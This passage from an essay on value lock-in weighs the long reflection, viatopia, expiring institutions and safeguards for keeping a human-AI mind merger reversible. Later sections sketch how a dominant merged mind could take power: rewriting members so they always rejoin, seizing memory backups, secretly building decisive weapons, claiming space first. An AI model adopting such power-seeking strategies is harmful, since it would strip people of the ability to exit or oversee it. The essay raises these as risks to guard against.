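But the rules aren't neutral. A population limit holds back a culture that would otherwise spread by having children, and free speech is incompatible with a society built on unquestioning obedience. Pope, in *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, considers a plural future with a few hard rules, such as no interstellar war and no runaway colonisation. He expects right-libertarians to call this a permanent tyranny because it would stop people from using their own resources as they liked. He replies that the selfishness of a few should not close off good lives for astronomically many others.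 With or without such rules, some people's idea of a good future is excluded. MacAskill accepts that the choice is partly about values. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

People may sometimes have to commit before they have had time to think. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two great powers with an even chance of winning a decisive advantage over each other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser just one. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. If every tenfold gain is worth the same to them, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps above one and two below 10,000,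 while the agreement guarantees fifty times as much. But once it becomes clear who is winning, the stronger side has little reason to sign.

The world would then have at least two systems that people could compare, instead of one ruler nobody could escape. Groups planning to merge could make the same bargain before anyone knew which merged mind would be strongest, though this is an inference from the example. The bargain would also depend on enforcement, which is possible but far from certain, according to the essay.

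### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity think for a very long time before doing anything it can't undo. Under Ord's plan, which Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, humanity would first make the risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low. People would then work out what they truly want, in a period Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Ord suggests the reflection might take centuries or more, while MacAskill has mentioned a million years. In another version, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be 0.001% of a future lasting a billion years.

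One reason to go to this trouble is that the best uses of the future may not be obvious. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that careful planning with the help of superintelligence could find them and prevent errors on the scale of spreading slavery to other star systems.

Merger is an awkward case for the plan. Ord's examples of steps to postpone include genetically improving our biology and letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms, and joining minds seems at least as drastic. Yet *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description of the process that allows for people to have "improved cognitive ability" while they reflect, and merged minds might notice mistakes that no separate person could. But if people merged to think better, they would make one of the largest decisions before reflecting on it. This is a strong reason to look for a reversible form of merger.

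Merged minds might also hope to finish sooner. At a thousand times human speed, 10,000 years of thought would take ten years. But Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 Forethought essay, includes the warning that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". If changing as a person takes time that faster computing can't shorten, a fast mind might collect every argument within ten years and still not be ready to judge them.

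The reflection might never finish. *6 thinking (ever better) will continue* questions whether history could naturally divide into a period of working things out and a later period of acting on the results. If there is always more to discover about what is worth wanting, a plan that ends with carrying out the answer would end the reflection too early.

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one version. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He rejects aiming at a fixed utopia because past generations' utopias often look dreadful to us. He also thinks that solving problems one at a time, which Popper recommended as "piecemeal engineering", isn't enough when superintelligence raises many huge problems at once and people must decide which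 to tackle first. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes keeping many futures possible and making the arrangement stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. The lock-in paradox therefore remains, and he leaves the details for later essays.

### Who guards the reflection?

Hanson's main objection is that any power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could itself freeze values. He thinks competition may eventually make values converge anyway, but guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations or "global mobs" regulated it. In his 2022 review, he complained that MacAskill had not even considered the danger.

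He also thinks the plan would require far more control than its supporters realise. Within a few decades, ordinary choices about work, family and technology add up to changes that nobody could realistically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. People would get used to a static world of debate, many would come to think it ideal, and a small group with a veto could keep it going forever. If fifty groups must all agree before the reflection can end, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all fifty agree is about 0.5%.

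Ord asks for less than Hanson describes. He would restrict steps that could lock in large parts of the future, and he guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would provide enough security. He too fears that a world government could lock in bad values. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker against a ban on a few weapons than against MacAskill's limits on dominant countries, since enforcing those limits would require a power stronger than the countries themselves.

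MacAskill has since taken up the danger of concentrated power in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), where his list of ways to keep options open begins with preventing autocracy. He warns that even a democracy should not come to dominate the world, and suggests that armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers and that several branches of government oversee it. He also admits that some plans for slowing AI down could leave one extremely powerful body in charge. A single mind that promised to protect everyone's freedom to reflect would be such a body, with no other branch of government to check it.

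A reflection could go wrong even under a trustworthy guardian. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world suffer for it in war, trade and engineering, and that without those consequences ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or made dissent embarrassing. Its evidence is thin. It mostly contrasts universities with businesses and points to the lack of any great advance in Japan while it was closed to outsiders. The essay also argues that two of MacAskill's rules conflict. He wants people to move freely because their choices are evidence about which societies are better, but a country that had reached its population limit would have to turn people away.

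One remedy is to make the rules expire. MacAskill recommends that new global institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. An expiry date would remove the small group's veto in Hanson's scenario, because the rules would lapse without everyone else's consent.

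For a mind that thought a thousand times faster than people, 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation rather than a set number of years. For that mind, the law might expire after about a week.

Expiry dates have drawbacks too. Forethought's essay on early agreements warns that both sides might race to be in the stronger position when a deal came up for renewal, and the deal might collapse before then. Letting a ban on civilisation-ending weapons lapse by accident would also be dangerous. It would make more sense to fix permanently only the rules that guard against disasters civilisation could not recover from, and to put an expiry date on the rest.

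### A parliament that nobody can abolish

Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few chosen sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Suppose a group of linked minds sets up a parliament that can change any law except the one requiring elections. Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the definition and on whether the question is about the elections or the parliament's decisions.

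| Definition | The elections | The parliament's decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finnveden and colleagues: far fewer outcomes remain likely than before | Locked in | Locked in only if a very well-informed observer could now rule out most of the results that were once likely |
| Ord: almost impossible to change | Locked in | Open while the voters are able to choose differently |
| MacAskill: lasting effects that could easily have been otherwise | Count, if they change how good we should expect the future to be | Count if founding the parliament lastingly shifts them for better or worse |

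If the streams of attention in a pooled mind had nearly the same values, every election might have a foreseeable result. Finnveden and colleagues would then call the parliament's values locked in, even though the mind still counted the votes. Under Ord's definition, it would be unclear whether they were locked in.

An institution devoted to moral reflection does not lock in the result if all careful thinkers would reach the same values anyway. If the result instead depends on which argument people hear first, it stays open until they settle on an answer.

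The founders could also let the parliament abolish elections, to avoid binding their successors. But if each of a thousand parliaments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, elections would probably disappear. Requiring two successive parliaments to agree would lower the total risk to about one in a thousand if their decisions were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, since a movement that won one election would often win the next. Such a rule would make abolishing elections very hard but not impossible, which may be the best anyone can do.

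### Keeping a merger open

Work on lock-in is mostly about states, AI and space, so applying its proposals to a human-AI merger is an inference unless a source discusses merging itself.

amelia's post about merging directly supports the right to stay out, saying that ideally everyone could choose. This right guards against a world in which nobody is left to live differently or to criticise the merged mind from outside. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* similarly says that empires could oppress people less when those people could flee to the hills. The right also protects conscience, which Crooked Timber criticises MacAskill for neglecting. Someone who refuses to merge on grounds of conscience shouldn't have to show that her refusal benefits humanity.

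A dominant mind could undo the right not to join without forcing anyone, by buying up the land and electricity that outsiders needed. Even without that, voluntary joining might be enough to empty the outside. If 1% of the remaining outsiders chose to join each year and no new ones were born, fewer than 1% would be left after 500 years. At that rate, the last of eight billion people would join after about 2,300 years. Outsiders would survive as a group only if they kept having children and enough of those children stayed out.

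The ability to separate again guards against regret. Sotala and Valpola left open whether merged minds could part without serious damage, but anyone who left would at least need something to run on and enough memories of her own to be a particular person. She would also need a way to decide to leave, and after a complete merger there might be no separate person to make that decision. Designers could therefore make separation the default by having the mind divide at fixed intervals and letting each former member choose whether to rejoin. This idea is an inference from MacAskill's expiry dates.

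A dominant mind could keep the separations but alter its members so that they always chose to come back, which would make the separations meaningless. Members could also forget how to live alone. Forethought's essay on early agreements suggests that rival powers could merge some of their functions so that each depended on the other, much as European Union members did. This dependence discourages betrayal, but for the same reason it makes leaving harder.

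People may also join a merger too hastily. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. Because of cases like this, the same essay suggests letting people stake only a fraction of their future resources, such as 10%, in early deals. A similar limit on what a person could put into a merger would leave her something to live on if she left.

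Independent copies of memory would guard against a mind that changed without noticing or rewrote its past. Finnveden and colleagues propose stored minds as a way to keep goals fixed. Using them for the opposite purpose, to keep the future open, is this report's inference. If the merged mind controlled the copies and restored itself from them whenever it drifted, they would help to lock it in. If outsiders held them, a copy from before the merger could judge what the mind had become, and former members could recover what they had lost. However, a dominant mind could seize the copies or ignore them. Holders could publish a short code calculated from each copy, which would reveal any later tampering but could not prevent deletion.

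MacAskill proposes keeping groups apart on purpose, at least in the sense that he wants more cultural diversity and political experimentation and wants to stop any one culture from conquering the others. Applying this to merged minds is an inference. Separation guards against an error that everyone shares, and Derex and Boyd's divided groups found remedies that fully connected groups missed, which is some evidence that it can help. But, as Hanson pointed out, if one mind enforces the separation, that mind can also end it or decide which experiments to permit.

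The groups could instead restrain one another. Forethought's essay on early agreements describes rivals that grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, so that none gets far enough ahead to win. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked partly like this, by limiting defences so that both sides remained vulnerable. Mutual restraint would work for merged minds only if each could see what the others were building, because a mind that made a decisive weapon in secret could take over before anyone retaliated.

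Space settlements that are hard to reach guard against a single power controlling everyone. Signal delay would make it hard for one mind to think across great distances, and if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks, a group that left Earth could keep its own values even if everyone who stayed merged. The idea of settling space to escape merger is an inference, and it conflicts with MacAskill's advice to delay settling space so that options stay open. The distance and defenses that protected a settlement from conquest would also make it hard for outsiders to help its people if it became a tyranny.

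A dominant mind would do best to act before anyone left for space. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed a nearer-term version of this, in which the United States might hold about 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship was flying and could use it to keep rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with jamming, lasers or attacks on launch sites, but a mind that had absorbed nearly everyone would face much weaker resistance. It could also claim the destinations first. MacAskill estimates in his Forethought essay on path-dependence that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. People who set out later might therefore find the mind's machines already there.
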